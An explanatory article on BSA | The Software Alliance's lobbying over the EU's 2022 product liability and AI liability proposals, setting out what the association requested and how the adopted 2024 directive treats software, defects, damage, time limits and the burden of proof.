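# BSA | The Software Alliance on the EU AI Liability Directive and Product Liability Directive

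## BSA and the EU's two liability proposals of 2022

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed two directives on compensation for harm. A directive is an EU law that each member state writes into its own national law. The *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022), or draft PLD, was to replace the EU's 1985 product liability law and cover software. The *AI Liability Directive* (2022), or AILD, was to make it easier for victims to sue when somebody's fault led an AI system to cause damage. BSA, a trade association of software companies, lobbied on both. The EU adopted a revised version of the draft PLD in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AILD in 2025.

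### Whom BSA represents

BSA is the trade association of the enterprise software industry, whose customers are mostly other businesses. It called itself "BSA | The Software Alliance" in 2022 and the "Business Software Alliance" by 2025. BSA's *Response to the European Commission's consultation on civil liability* (2022), filed eight months before the two proposals appeared, lists 36 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, Workday and Siemens Industry Software. A few members, such as Dropbox and Zoom, also sell to the general public. BSA (2025) announced five more members, including Amadeus, which makes software for the travel industry, and Avalara, whose software automates tax compliance.

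A supplier of this kind rarely deals with the person its software might harm. In BSA's two examples, one developer sells an AI language recognition system to a car manufacturer, which builds it into a vehicle, and another sells banks an AI tool that scores consumer loans. The driver or borrower has no contract with the developer and may not know it exists. The car manufacturer or bank that puts the software to use (the deployer) also shapes the outcome, since it chooses the task and often orders the software to its own specification.

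A developer's potential loss depends on which of these companies the injured person may sue. If the injured person can sue only the deployer, the deployer has to recover its loss from the developer under their contract, which can cap or exclude the sum. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or 1985 Directive, forbids producers to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person by contract, and the Commission kept the ban in the draft PLD. BSA's members therefore cannot use contracts to manage their exposure to claims from strangers, which made the division of liability along the supply chain their main concern.

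### Strict and fault-based liability

Under fault-based liability, someone cut by an exploding lemonade bottle must show that the bottler fell short of a required standard of conduct, for instance by skipping an inspection of the glass. The bottler has the records that would prove this. The bottler owes nothing if it inspected every bottle properly but missed a hidden flaw.

Under strict liability, the bottler can be liable even if it was careful. The injured person must prove the damage, a defect in the bottle, and the causal link between the two. Under the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, so a lemonade bottle that explodes is defective. The bottler can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the bottle left its control, or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it.

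Fault-based liability is mostly a matter of national law and has a wider scope, covering services as well as products, and companies as well as private persons. Its weakness is that fault is hard to prove. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the draft PLD, the EU adopted strict liability for products because victims found this very hard as production grew more complex during the twentieth century.

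### The 1985 Directive and the software question

The 1985 Directive let individuals claim for death and personal injury, and for damage above 500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) to property in private use. Its definition of "producer" covered makers of components and raw materials, importers, and any company that put its own brand on the product. Claimants had three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, but their right to sue expired ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. The Directive excluded unprocessed farm products and game until a 1999 amendment.

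The text did not mention software. It defined a product as "all movables" and added that this included electricity. According to the law firm Linklaters' *Liability for Software under the current Product Liability Directive*, lawyers broadly agreed that the definition covered software on a disc or inside a machine's control unit. They disagreed about standalone software, such as an app that a user downloads. Some argued that electricity was the only exception, since the legislature had added no other intangible. Others replied that the drafters had nothing else to add, because in the 1980s nobody was industrially producing any other intangible for large numbers of end users.

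In June 2021, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Krone* that wrong health advice in a newspaper was a service, not a product, and did not make the newspaper itself defective. The judgment left the question open. The Court relied on the word "movables", which supports the narrow reading, but it also considered what the legislature had meant to cover. Linklaters pointed out that the law's purpose, a fair allocation of the risks of modern technical production, fits software developers far better than newspaper publishers.

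Austria and Belgium read the definition of a product as limited to tangible items. Trade associations gave the European Commission contradictory accounts of the law in 2021. MedTech Europe, which represents the medical technology industry, held that separately supplied software already counted as a product, while BSA held that software counted only if it was physically inside a product at the time of sale. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, worried about a consumer who downloads another company's upgrade into a domestic robot that then causes harm. The robot's manufacturer can answer that the defect arose after the sale, and the upgrade's developer can answer that software is not a product. If both defences succeed, the owner must prove fault under national law.

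### The two proposals side by side

The draft PLD settled the dispute over whether standalone software is a product by listing software as one. The AILD dealt with fault-based liability, the other branch of liability law.

| | Draft PLD | AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All products, expressly including software and AI systems | AI systems only |
| Who may claim | Individuals, or heirs, insurers and representatives in their place | Individuals, companies and public bodies, or others in their place |
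| Against whom | The manufacturer of the product or of a defective component, software developers included; importers and certain other intermediaries if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Anyone whose fault influenced the AI system: provider, developer or user |
| Kinds of damage | Material loss from death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), from damage to property other than purely professional property, and from loss or corruption of data | Whatever national law compensates, which may include discrimination or breach of privacy |
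| Basis | Strict liability | Fault under national law, with easier proof |
| Room for national variation | Almost none | Member states may keep rules that favour claimants more |

The draft PLD covers only one of BSA's two examples. If a defect in the car's language recognition system injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian has a strict liability claim under the draft PLD against the car manufacturer or the developer of the component. A borrower turned down by a biased scoring tool has no claim under the draft PLD, because the borrower has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. That borrower needs a fault claim under national law against the bank or the developer, which the AILD would have made easier to prove. But the European Commission excluded cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a human then decides, so the AILD would not apply if a loan officer weighed the score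 and refused the loan. This exclusion matters for enterprise software, much of which informs decisions that employees make.

The Commission called the two proposals a package because each covered a type of liability that the other did not. The AILD made claims under existing national rules easier to bring, without creating a new ground for compensation. EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a guide that reproduces Commission material, adds that the Commission gave both proposals similar wording and tools so that victims would find consistent rules whichever type of claim they brought. The tools were court-ordered disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court treats as established until the defendant disproves them.

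The AILD also relied on a third text, the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which aims to prevent harm but does not compensate anyone for it. The European Commission took the AILD's definitions from the AI Act, along with the category of high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's stricter requirements. The AI Act would require companies to keep documentation and logs on those systems but would give injured people no right to see them, so the AILD would let courts order their disclosure. A company's breach of certain AI Act duties could also count as the fault on which a claim was based. In September 2022 the AI Act was still only a proposal, so the Commission put its references to it in square brackets, to be filled in later.

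### BSA's case for waiting

BSA filed its submission on 10 January 2022, the last day of the Commission's consultation, and mainly asked the Commission to take more time. It argued that the 1985 Directive had worked well alongside national liability law for over 35 years because its rules were clear and technology-neutral. It called many of the problems in the consultation paper "speculative or unsubstantiated" and said the Commission should first compile real-world case studies. The Commission had cited a finding that failure to prove causation accounted for 53% of rejected claims. BSA answered that it was unclear whether those claims involved software, and that the underlying evaluation suggested they concerned medical devices and medicines.

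It is hard to accept that the definition of a product was "clear" when two member states had narrowed it and trade associations, including BSA, were telling the Commission opposite things about what it meant.

BSA had a point about the shortage of evidence. The evaluation that the European Commission relied on found 798 product liability cases in the courts between 2000 and 2016, of which claimants won 476. Only one case concerned harm from software. The Commission conceded that the total was probably too low, since many settlements are confidential and many lower courts do not publish their judgments. The single software case could mean that software seldom injures people, or that people it does injure learn they have no good claim and never file one. Case studies from court files would not show which explanation is right.

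The European Commission expected that covering software, together with some related changes, would raise compensation by between EUR 0.15 million and EUR 22.13 million a year, a range of nearly 150 to one. In the same analysis, it estimated that producers' insurance would cost an extra EUR 4.35 million to EUR 8.69 million a year. The benefit of acting early was therefore uncertain, but the expected cost was modest.

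BSA's argument about timing was stronger. The AI Act placed its main duties on the "provider" of an AI system, and the EU institutions were still debating how to allocate responsibilities under it. BSA warned that if the Commission legislated on liability first, the company responsible for safety might not be the one that was liable. The reason for easing proof was that claimants lacked information, but the AI Act's transparency duties might also give them that information. Other rules were new too. Member states had to apply the EU's Digital Content Directive, which gives consumers remedies for faulty digital content, only from 1 January 2022, nine days before BSA wrote. BSA wanted all of these laws in force, and their effects assessed, before any change to liability.

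The square brackets in the AILD suggest that aligning it with the AI Act was a real problem. But no version of the AI Act under discussion would have compensated victims or given them access to a company's logs, so waiting for the Act could not have resolved the question of compensation. BSA seems to have expected that the Commission might proceed anyway, because it added fallback requests to respect the difference between software and physical products, avoid special rules for AI, and limit liability without fault or defect to the highest-risk AI systems.

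### The Commission's reply

The European Commission answered that the existing rules would change even if the EU did not act. It argued that judges faced with opaque AI systems would adapt the rules case by case to reach just results, in ways businesses could not predict. It also expected national legislatures to act, since the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned initiatives to clarify liability. Because the law of the country where damage occurs normally governs such a claim, a company that sold across the EU could face 27 different regimes. The Commission also cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most frequently named external obstacle.

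This was also a forecast, since the five strategy papers only mentioned an initiative and were not legislation. The Commission was asking for action because of a risk of divergence, much as BSA was asking for delay in the hope of alignment. The argument also fits the draft PLD better than the AILD. Member states could hardly depart from the draft PLD, whereas the AILD left the definition of fault, the kinds of compensable damage and the standard of proof to national law. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study of the directive that the EU adopted on 23 October 2024, notes that the EU still has no harmonised scheme of liability for negligently causing personal injury.

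The Commission made some concessions on evidence. Its consultation paper had promised a "staged approach", which BSA hoped would mean passing the other digital laws before considering liability. Instead, the Commission proposed easing the burden of proof immediately through the AILD, and later reviewing data on incidents to decide whether AI needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

### Timeline

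- 10 January 2022: BSA asks the Commission to wait for evidence and for the AI Act before it changes liability law.
- 28 September 2022: The Commission publishes the draft PLD and the AILD.
- March 2023: BSA asks the EU to take AI systems out of the draft PLD and leave them to the AILD.
- 23 October 2024: The European Parliament and the Council adopt the new PLD, Directive (EU) 2024/2853.
- January 2025: BSA calls on the Commission to withdraw the AILD.
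- February 2025: The Commission announces that it will do so.
- October 2025: The Commission formally withdraws the AILD.
- 9 December 2026: Deadline for member states to write the new PLD into national law. The 1985 Directive continues to govern products that reached the market before then.

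## Whether software is a product and which company pays first

Six months after the Commission published the draft PLD, BSA (2023) responded with eight pages of recommendations. The most far-reaching would have excluded standalone software from the law, or at least made a developer's customers liable before the developer. Others would have narrowed the definition of a defect and the kinds of harm that qualify for compensation, and shortened the period of liability. The EU rejected the far-reaching requests and met several of the smaller ones, at least in part.

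### Standalone software

Enterprise software usually has many settings, and the customer decides which to use and for what. BSA argued that this made standalone software more like a service than a product, especially when the developer runs it on its own servers and customers reach it over the internet (software as a service). Under strict liability, BSA said, developers would be liable for uses they could not control and would respond by offering simpler software.

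Bauer and Sisto (2023), in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a report for the think tank ECIPE, extended the argument to insurance. An insurer cannot easily price the risk of a word processor or a payroll program without knowing what buyers will do with it. They cited a Commission estimate that the wider scope, together with other changes, would raise liability premiums by 25% on average. They also found that legal uncertainty reduces output in technology-intensive industries, but their indices covered many kinds of legal risk, so this finding does not estimate the cost of this particular change.

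Software can have many uses and still be a product, as steel and electricity were under the 1985 Directive. A developer does not have to pay for every harmful use, because the claimant must prove a defect and the court considers which uses were reasonably foreseeable. For example, a patient harmed because a hospital timed drug doses with payroll software would struggle to show that the software was defective.

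The European Commission had answered the comparison with services a month before BSA's paper, in its *Non-paper on digital elements of the proposal for a new PLD* (2023), a note to national delegations. The Commission pointed out that a defective plane is still a product even though an airline sells a service, and saw no reason to treat software differently. As examples of dangerous standalone software, it gave a medical program that fails to alert a doctor to a heart attack and a navigation app whose design distracts the driver. Bauer and Sisto replied that standalone software "cannot physically act upon any person or property". But they also expected property damage claims over a very wide range of software, including smart heating and home security systems.

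The EU sided with the Commission and included software as a product in Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the new PLD. Recital 13 applies this to software on a device, in the cloud or supplied as a service. The draft PLD mentioned the cloud but not software as a service, which the Council of the EU had added to a compromise text by February 2023. Recital 13 also lists AI systems as software, so BSA's separate request to leave AI to the AILD failed too. The narrow exceptions are free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and mere information, such as the text of an e-book or source code on its own.

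BSA's comparison still matters in borderline cases because recital 17 excludes services as such from the law. The European Law Institute expects that the Court of Justice will have to distinguish products from services, and proposes asking who really uses the software, meaning who chooses it, decides when to run it, feeds it data and checks its output. A bank that enters customers' data into a credit scoring tool whenever it likes is using the tool, so the developer has supplied a product. If the bank instead sends the data to a company that runs the tool and returns a score, that company is the user and is probably providing a service. The company might still be liable as the manufacturer if it built the software for its own use. BSA's members mostly sell tools that the customer's own employees operate, such as customer databases and workplace collaboration software, and these are products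 under this test.

If the EU did cover standalone software, BSA wanted strict liability only for "abnormally dangerous activities" in which software might cause severe harm. The phrase echoes an American rule for activities such as blasting, under which the operator pays even if nothing was defective. Product liability depends on a defect, so it covers ordinary products too. Low-risk software rarely injures anyone, so it leads to few claims, but under BSA's threshold the few people it injured would have had to prove fault. The new PLD has no such threshold, and under recital 30 a high risk of injury only raises the level of safety the public may expect.

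BSA also warned of a conflict with EU trade policy. World Trade Organization rules on goods generally forbid countries from treating imports worse than domestic products. According to BSA, the Commission had for years told trading partners that software, especially when delivered electronically, was a service. This helped the Commission defend member states' local content rules promoting European culture. BSA thought that defence would be harder once an EU law classified software as a product. But the draft PLD already treated software as a product only "for the purposes of applying no-fault liability", and recital 13 keeps those words. A trading partner could still quote the directive in a dispute, though a definition limited to liability has little bearing on how a trade treaty classifies software.

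BSA added that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation did not treat standalone software as a product. Other EU safety law does treat it as one. The European Law Institute notes that the Cyber Resilience Act, a cybersecurity law the EU adopted on the same day as the new PLD, uses the term "software product".

### Which company pays first

BSA wanted the directive to define a "software developer" and a "software deployer" and to make the deployer initially liable. Where software was a component of a larger product, the final product's manufacturer would be initially liable instead. Either company could then seek compensation from the developer under their contract. BSA argued that the company deciding how to use software is best placed to prevent harm. It also argued that consumers, who may not know who made each component, should not have to search the supply chain for the right defendant.

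The draft PLD put no such burden on consumers, since it let them choose which of the two manufacturers to sue. Someone who knew only the car's brand could sue the carmaker alone. BSA's proposal would have removed the option of suing the software developer first.

The EU kept the option of claiming against either manufacturer. In the consolidated text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), Article 8(1) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, and recital 36 confirms that the injured person may claim from both. Their liability is joint and several under Article 12(1), so the injured person can recover the full sum from either company, but only once.

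Victims benefit from having a second defendant and lose almost nothing. If the carmaker goes bankrupt, the developer still owes full compensation. The carmaker cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it is also liable for defective components it built into the car. A case against two companies may take longer and cost more, but the victim decides whether to sue both. If victims do lose out, it is more likely to be as consumers. Bauer and Sisto expected developers to pass on their insurance costs or withdraw products from the EU.

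BSA's proposal fits standalone software even less well. The European Law Institute gives the example of a hospital that uses another company's AI system to detect cancer. The system wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as free of cancer, treatment comes too late and the patient dies. The developer supplied a product, but the hospital provided a service, so the new PLD offers a claim only against the developer. In 2011, the Court of Justice took a similar view of a hospital that used another company's defective heated mattress. Making the hospital pay first would have required a new strict liability rule for service providers. Without one, the patient's family would have had to prove the hospital's fault before anyone paid.

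The directive takes some account of who controlled the software. Under Article 8(2), a deployer counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies software outside the developer's control and then puts it into service. Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker that proves the defect came from the design of the final product or from the final manufacturer's instructions. This exemption protects a developer that followed a carmaker's flawed specification and kept the records to prove it.

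Contracts keep much of the role that BSA wanted for them, but only between businesses. Article 15 keeps the 1985 Directive's ban on contracting out of liability to the injured person. Once one company has paid, Article 14 lets it pursue the others that are liable, under national law. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small developer's software into its product may agree in advance not to recover its loss from that developer. A small enterprise under EU rules has fewer than 50 employees, counted together with its linked companies, so few of BSA's members are likely to qualify. For larger developers, the effect of such an agreement seems to depend on national law.

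### Defects and the developer's control

BSA complained that the draft did not identify the legal obligations whose breach would make software defective. Some laws that might supply a standard, such as the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, were still being negotiated. The EU has since adopted both, and under Article 7(1) a product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. But BSA's complaint about uncertainty still largely applies, because the general test of the safety a person is entitled to expect remains. The European Law Institute values this test's flexibility but accepts that it makes results hard to predict, particularly for software, in which some errors are unavoidable.

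BSA asked for cybersecurity flaws to be kept out of the definition of a defect. It argued that attackers constantly find new weaknesses, and that companies afraid of liability for unknowable vulnerabilities would delay the releases that protect users. However, Article 11(1)(e) of the Product Liability Directive keeps the exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. A company does not qualify merely because it was unaware of the defect, and member states may remove the exemption for specific types of product. The relevant period also includes the time during which the company controls the product, so a flaw that was unknowable at launch can become the company's responsibility once researchers publish it, if the company can still send out a fix.

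The European Parliament and Council rejected the request. Article 7(2)(f) requires courts to consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and under recital 32 a vulnerability can make a product defective. Under Article 13(1), a hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. These rules are less sweeping than BSA feared, because the directive limits which harms can be compensated. It covers the destruction and corruption of data but not its disclosure, so a flaw that only lets an attacker copy customer records cannot lead to a claim, though one that lets an attacker disable a car's brakes can.

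Some AI systems continue to learn after they reach the customer, and BSA asked how courts would treat learning outside the developer's control. The Commission reasoned that people may expect a system's designers to prevent it from becoming dangerous. The European Parliament and Council made this more explicit than it was in the draft. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

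That reasoning is weaker when a business customer retrains a system on its own data. If the retraining is a substantial modification outside the developer's control, the customer may become the manufacturer. But Article 4(5) also treats a developer as in control if it can still supply updates, as is usual with software as a service. The directive does not make clear how these two rules interact.

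BSA's objection to the rules on updates was partly a misreading. Under Article 11(2), manufacturers can't use the defence that a defect arose after sale if it comes from software or a lack of updates necessary for safety, and these are within their control. BSA read the draft as requiring developers to provide updates for ten years, and asked to exclude versions they no longer support. The last sentence of recital 51, which was not in the draft, rules out any obligation to provide updates.

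A developer that could still fix a dangerous flaw in an old version but chooses not to may have to pay for the resulting damage. The European Parliament and Council made no exception for unsupported versions, although under recital 30 a product's expected lifespan helps determine how much safety people may expect. Under recital 51, a developer that supplied an update is not liable for the owner's failure to install it.

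BSA did better on "connectors", the links that let one company's software exchange data with another's. The draft defined a manufacturer's control as authorising the integration of a component, and its recital 15 extended control to digital services that the manufacturer merely recommended. BSA feared that offering a connector would count as authorising whatever a customer attached to it, and asked for a stronger verb, such as "instruct". The directive uses the arguably weaker phrase "authorises or consents to", but recital 18 meets most of BSA's objection. Under that recital, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service. A developer that presents another company's service as part of its own product can still be liable for defects in that service. In recital 50's example, a television maker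 that advertises a video app is liable for defects in the app, even if the viewer has to download it from another company's website.

### Damage and time limits

BSA opposed compensation for lost data, arguing that it would duplicate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The two overlap less than this suggests, because the GDPR compensates people when a company processes personal data unlawfully, which is little help to someone when a faulty program wipes their hard drive.

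The new PLD keeps the category but covers less data than the European Commission proposed. The proposal covered data "not used exclusively for professional purposes", while Article 6(1)(c) covers data "not used for professional purposes". The draft would have covered a freelancer's address book that mixes friends and clients, but the final law does not. According to recital 22, the limit is meant to avoid too many lawsuits. Under recital 20, people who can restore their data from a backup at no cost have suffered no material loss. These limits exclude the business data that makes up most of what BSA's members store and process.

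BSA asked what "medically recognised" psychological harm meant and what a claimant would have to prove. Bauer and Sisto argued that medical opinions differ so often that courts in 27 countries could not apply the term consistently. The European Parliament and Council kept the term in Article 6(1)(a) and explained it in recital 21. The harm must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Courts should also consider the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. This answers most of BSA's question, but the recital does not specify who may certify the harm, and there is no financial threshold. Article 6(2) also goes beyond the draft by adding compensation for non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, where national law allows it.

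BSA also objected that a ten-year "limitation period" was too long for software. Its wording followed the Commission's draft recitals, but the new PLD keeps the two separate time limits of the 1985 Directive. Article 16 sets a three-year limitation period that depends on what the claimant knows or should know, and Article 17 sets a ten-year expiry period that applies regardless of the claimant's knowledge. If a household robot reached the market on 1 March 2027 and injured its owner on 1 March 2036, the limitation period would run until 2039, but the expiry period would require the owner to sue by 1 March 2037.

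BSA wanted a shorter liability period for software, aligned with the Digital Content Directive and the proposed Cyber Resilience Act, to reflect how long developers support their programs. Someone injured by an eight-year-old car might then have had a claim if a brake disc failed, but not if the braking software did. The EU kept the ten-year period and extended it to 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. The European Commission had proposed 15 years for those injuries. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does. The Commission gave the example of software that changes a motorbike's maximum speed.

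### The joint letters of 2023

On 24 May 2023, BSA and eight other associations sent EU lawmakers a letter, *Negotiations on the Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), asking them not to rush. It also made a new argument, that the directive should exclude software and AI because they can cause material harm only when integrated into a tangible product. A navigation app does need a phone to cause such harm, but the phone's manufacturer is not liable for an app the user installed independently, so excluding the app would leave an injured driver with no strict liability claim.

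The letter also asked for minimum and maximum amounts of damage, to prevent mass claims and keep products insurable. The 1985 Directive set a minimum for property damage and let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries. Bauer and Sisto wanted to keep both limits because one small defect in a popular program could lead to millions of claims. The new PLD has neither, and recital 56 rules out financial ceilings in national law.

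By October, BSA and seven other associations had accepted in the *Joint Industry Statement on PLD* (2023) that the directive would cover software, but they asked for narrower terms. They wanted it to cover software only to the extent that a product needed the software to function, which was also the Parliament's position. They asked that a cybersecurity flaw count as a defect only if it breached the law, that liability end with the software's expected lifecycle, and that compensation for lost data be limited to irreversible damage above EUR 1,000. The final text contains none of these limits, but it does require psychological harm to be medically certified, as they had also requested.

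### Requests and outcomes

BSA may not have caused the parts of the final text that match its requests. Before BSA raised the issue of connectors, the Commission had already distinguished between apps that a television maker authorises and apps that a viewer adds independently. Other associations also made some of the same requests.

| Request | Outcome | Provision of the new PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude standalone software, especially software as a service | Rejected; AI systems also covered | Article 4(1), recital 13 |
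| If covered, limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous uses | Rejected | Article 7(1) applies the same defect test to all products |
| Make the deployer liable before the developer | Rejected | Articles 4(10) and 8 |
| Make the final manufacturer liable before the component maker | Rejected; the victim may claim from either | Articles 8(1) and 12(1), recital 36 |
| Let businesses divide the cost by contract | Largely met between businesses, but not against victims | Articles 12(2), 14 and 15 |
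| Do not treat cybersecurity flaws as defects | Rejected | Article 7(2)(f), recital 32 |
| Clarify liability for learning outside the developer's control | Clarified, mostly against developers | Article 7(2)(c), recital 32 |
| Exclude versions that the developer no longer supports | Rejected, but no duty to supply updates | Article 11(2)(c), recital 51 |
| Do not treat a connector as authorisation | Largely met | Article 4(5), recital 18 |
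| Exclude loss of data | Partly met; professional and mixed-use data excluded | Article 6(1)(c), recitals 20 and 22 |
| Define medically recognised psychological harm | Largely met | Article 6(1)(a), recital 21 |
| Shorten the ten-year period for software | Rejected; 25 years for slow-emerging injuries | Article 17 |
| Set minimum and maximum damage thresholds (May 2023 letter) | Rejected | Articles 6 and 15, recital 56 |

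## Burden of proof and disclosure of evidence

Under either kind of liability, an injured person has to prove things that only the software's developer or operator can see. AI makes fault claims even harder to prove, because the AI system's output comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. To help claimants, both proposals included court-ordered disclosure and rebuttable presumptions. BSA doubted that people harmed by software needed this help, and objected to how the draft PLD provided it.

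### Evidence that proof is a problem

According to the Commission, 53% of rejected claims failed on causation. As BSA pointed out, this figure may mostly reflect medicines and medical devices. Another weakness is that it does not separate claims that failed because the claimant could not obtain the evidence from claims that failed because the product did not cause the damage.

The European Commission also relied on its public consultation. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) on AI liability, the AILD, reports that most of the 233 responses confirmed the problems with the burden of proof. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions overwhelmingly wanted EU action. Businesses were more cautious, but they preferred easing the burden of proof to imposing strict liability.

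The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) on defective products, the draft PLD, records 291 responses to what appears to be the same 12-week consultation. It reports that 77% of respondents thought technically complex products made it difficult for injured people to prove their claims. The share was 95% among consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public, and 38% among businesses and industry associations.

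More than a third of businesses agreed, which is notable because they would be the defendants. But these are opinions about complex products in general, from people who chose to respond. They do not show that people with good claims over software are losing them, so BSA's doubt was reasonable. That doubt is a weaker objection to the draft PLD than to the AILD. The draft PLD made proof easier for every kind of product, so difficulty proving claims about medicines could justify it, and BSA had asked for technology-neutral rules. The AILD applied only to AI, so justifying it required evidence about AI.

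### Suing the developer under the new PLD

Suppose that in 2027 a clinic gives a patient with diabetes a new cloud-based AI app. The app reads her glucose sensor, calculates her insulin dose and sends it straight to her pump. One night it orders three times the dose she needs, her blood sugar collapses and she spends a week in hospital. The developer counts as the app's manufacturer, so she can sue the developer without showing that it was careless.

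Article 10(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new PLD, still requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Her hospital records prove the damage, but she probably needs the developer's data to prove the defect and the causal link.

Under Article 9(1), the claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The pump's dose history and her medical records would probably be enough. The developer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as calculation logs, test results and reports of similar overdoses. Under Recital 42 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this can include new documents that the developer has to compile from its existing data.

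The court must presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The patient shows that the app breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A triple dose after normal sensor readings might qualify, but a dose 15% too high probably would not.

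Under Article 10(3), the court then presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Too much insulin typically causes dangerously low blood sugar, so a patient who has established that the app overdoses people does not have to prove the link separately.

The developer might instead disclose everything, but the records might still not show why the model produced that dose. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. Under recital 48, she has to argue, but not prove, that the difficulty is excessive, and she does not have to explain how the model works. Her expert might show that a defect is likely by running the same sensor readings through the app again and getting very different doses.

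The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that she told the app about a large meal and then did not eat it. If the evidence is on her phone, the developer can ask for it under Article 9(2), but must show why it needs the evidence for its defence.

### Suing the clinic under the AILD

The clinic provided a service, so the patient would need to bring a fault-based claim under national law. The AILD would have made that claim easier if the EU had adopted it. It would have applied here because the app controlled the pump without a nurse deciding on the dose.

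Article 3 allowed disclosure only for high-risk AI systems, so this example assumes that the app is one. The patient could have sought evidence before suing, whereas the new PLD leaves pre-trial disclosure to national law. She would first have asked the clinic for its settings and monitoring records. If it refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, but she would again have had to show that her claim was plausible. The order could have covered only what was necessary and proportionate. She could also have sought logs from the developer, but once she had sued the clinic, she would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get them from it.

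Suppose the app's instructions require clinics to set a maximum dose for each patient. If a patient sued and the clinic disobeyed a court order to disclose its settings, the court would presume that the clinic had breached its duty to follow this instruction. The clinic could rebut the presumption with evidence that it had set a maximum dose. A refusal to disclose the settings before the patient went to court would not trigger the presumption.

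The patient would still have to connect the breach to the overdose. Under Article 4, the court would presume that the clinic's fault led to the app's output if three conditions were met:

- The patient had proved, or the court had presumed, a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- The patient had proved that the output caused her injury.

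A missing dose limit would satisfy the first two conditions, but a failure to file paperwork with a regulator would not, because that would not have affected the dose. The clinic could block the presumption by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. It could also rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that the app ignored dose limits anyway.

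The AILD limited the presumption more strictly in fault claims against developers of high-risk systems. It would apply only if the developer had breached one of a short list of AI Act duties, covering training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and corrective action. For other AI systems, it would apply only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

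### Why these rules do not reverse the burden of proof

The European Commission considered fully reversing the burden of proof for product liability, so that once a product had caused damage, the producer would have had to prove that it was not defective. The Commission rejected this because it would expose manufacturers to much higher liability risks, which could hamper innovation and raise prices. It rejected a reversal in the AILD for similar reasons, although member states could have kept any reversal already in their national law.

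The rules the EU chose always require the claimant to prove something first. Under the new PLD, a patient who proves only that she fell ill while using an app loses. If the burden of proof were reversed, the developer would have to prove that no defect in the app caused her illness.

IADC's *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, a guide from an association of defence lawyers, describes the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in the claimant's favour, which can happen even when the defendant has disclosed everything required. This is legally wrong but may be close to the practical effect for opaque AI. Once the claimant has shown that a defect is likely, a developer that cannot explain its own model's output will struggle to rebut the presumption. Much depends on how courts interpret "likely". Recital 48 indicates only that the standard is lower than the high degree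 of probability that national law often requires.

The European Commission expected easier proof, together with looser limits on claims, to raise compensation by EUR 0.20 million to EUR 43.54 million a year. It expected producers' insurance to cost an extra EUR 14.35 million to EUR 28.71 million. Both upper estimates are higher than those for extending the law to software, so the Commission expected the rules on proof and claims to affect producers' costs more than the change of scope that BSA fought hardest.

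### BSA's objections and the final text

In March 2023, BSA complained about the draft PLD's rules on evidence. It called the threshold for disclosure "very low", asked for better protection of trade secrets, and said that nobody could tell which products were "technically complex". The EU changed the wording in several places, but more of the changes helped claimants than developers.

| Rule | Draft PLD | New PLD | Whom the change helps |
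|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for disclosure | Evidence that makes the claim plausible | Same | Neither |
| Once the claimant meets it | Courts can order disclosure | The defendant must disclose, subject to limits | Claimants |
| Limit on disclosure | Necessary and proportionate | Same, with a warning against non-specific searches | Developers, slightly |
| Protection of trade secrets in use | During proceedings; a recital adds "after" | During and after proceedings | Developers, slightly |
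| Disclosure by the claimant | No rule | Required if the defendant shows a need | Developers |
| Form of the evidence | No rule | Courts can require an understandable form | Mostly claimants |
| Cause of excessive difficulty | Technical or scientific complexity | Such complexity "in particular" | Claimants |
| What the claimant must then show | That the product contributed to the damage, and that a defect or causal link is likely | That a defect or causal link is likely | Claimants |
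| Factors that indicate complexity | Four, in recital 34 | The same four, in recital 48 | Neither |

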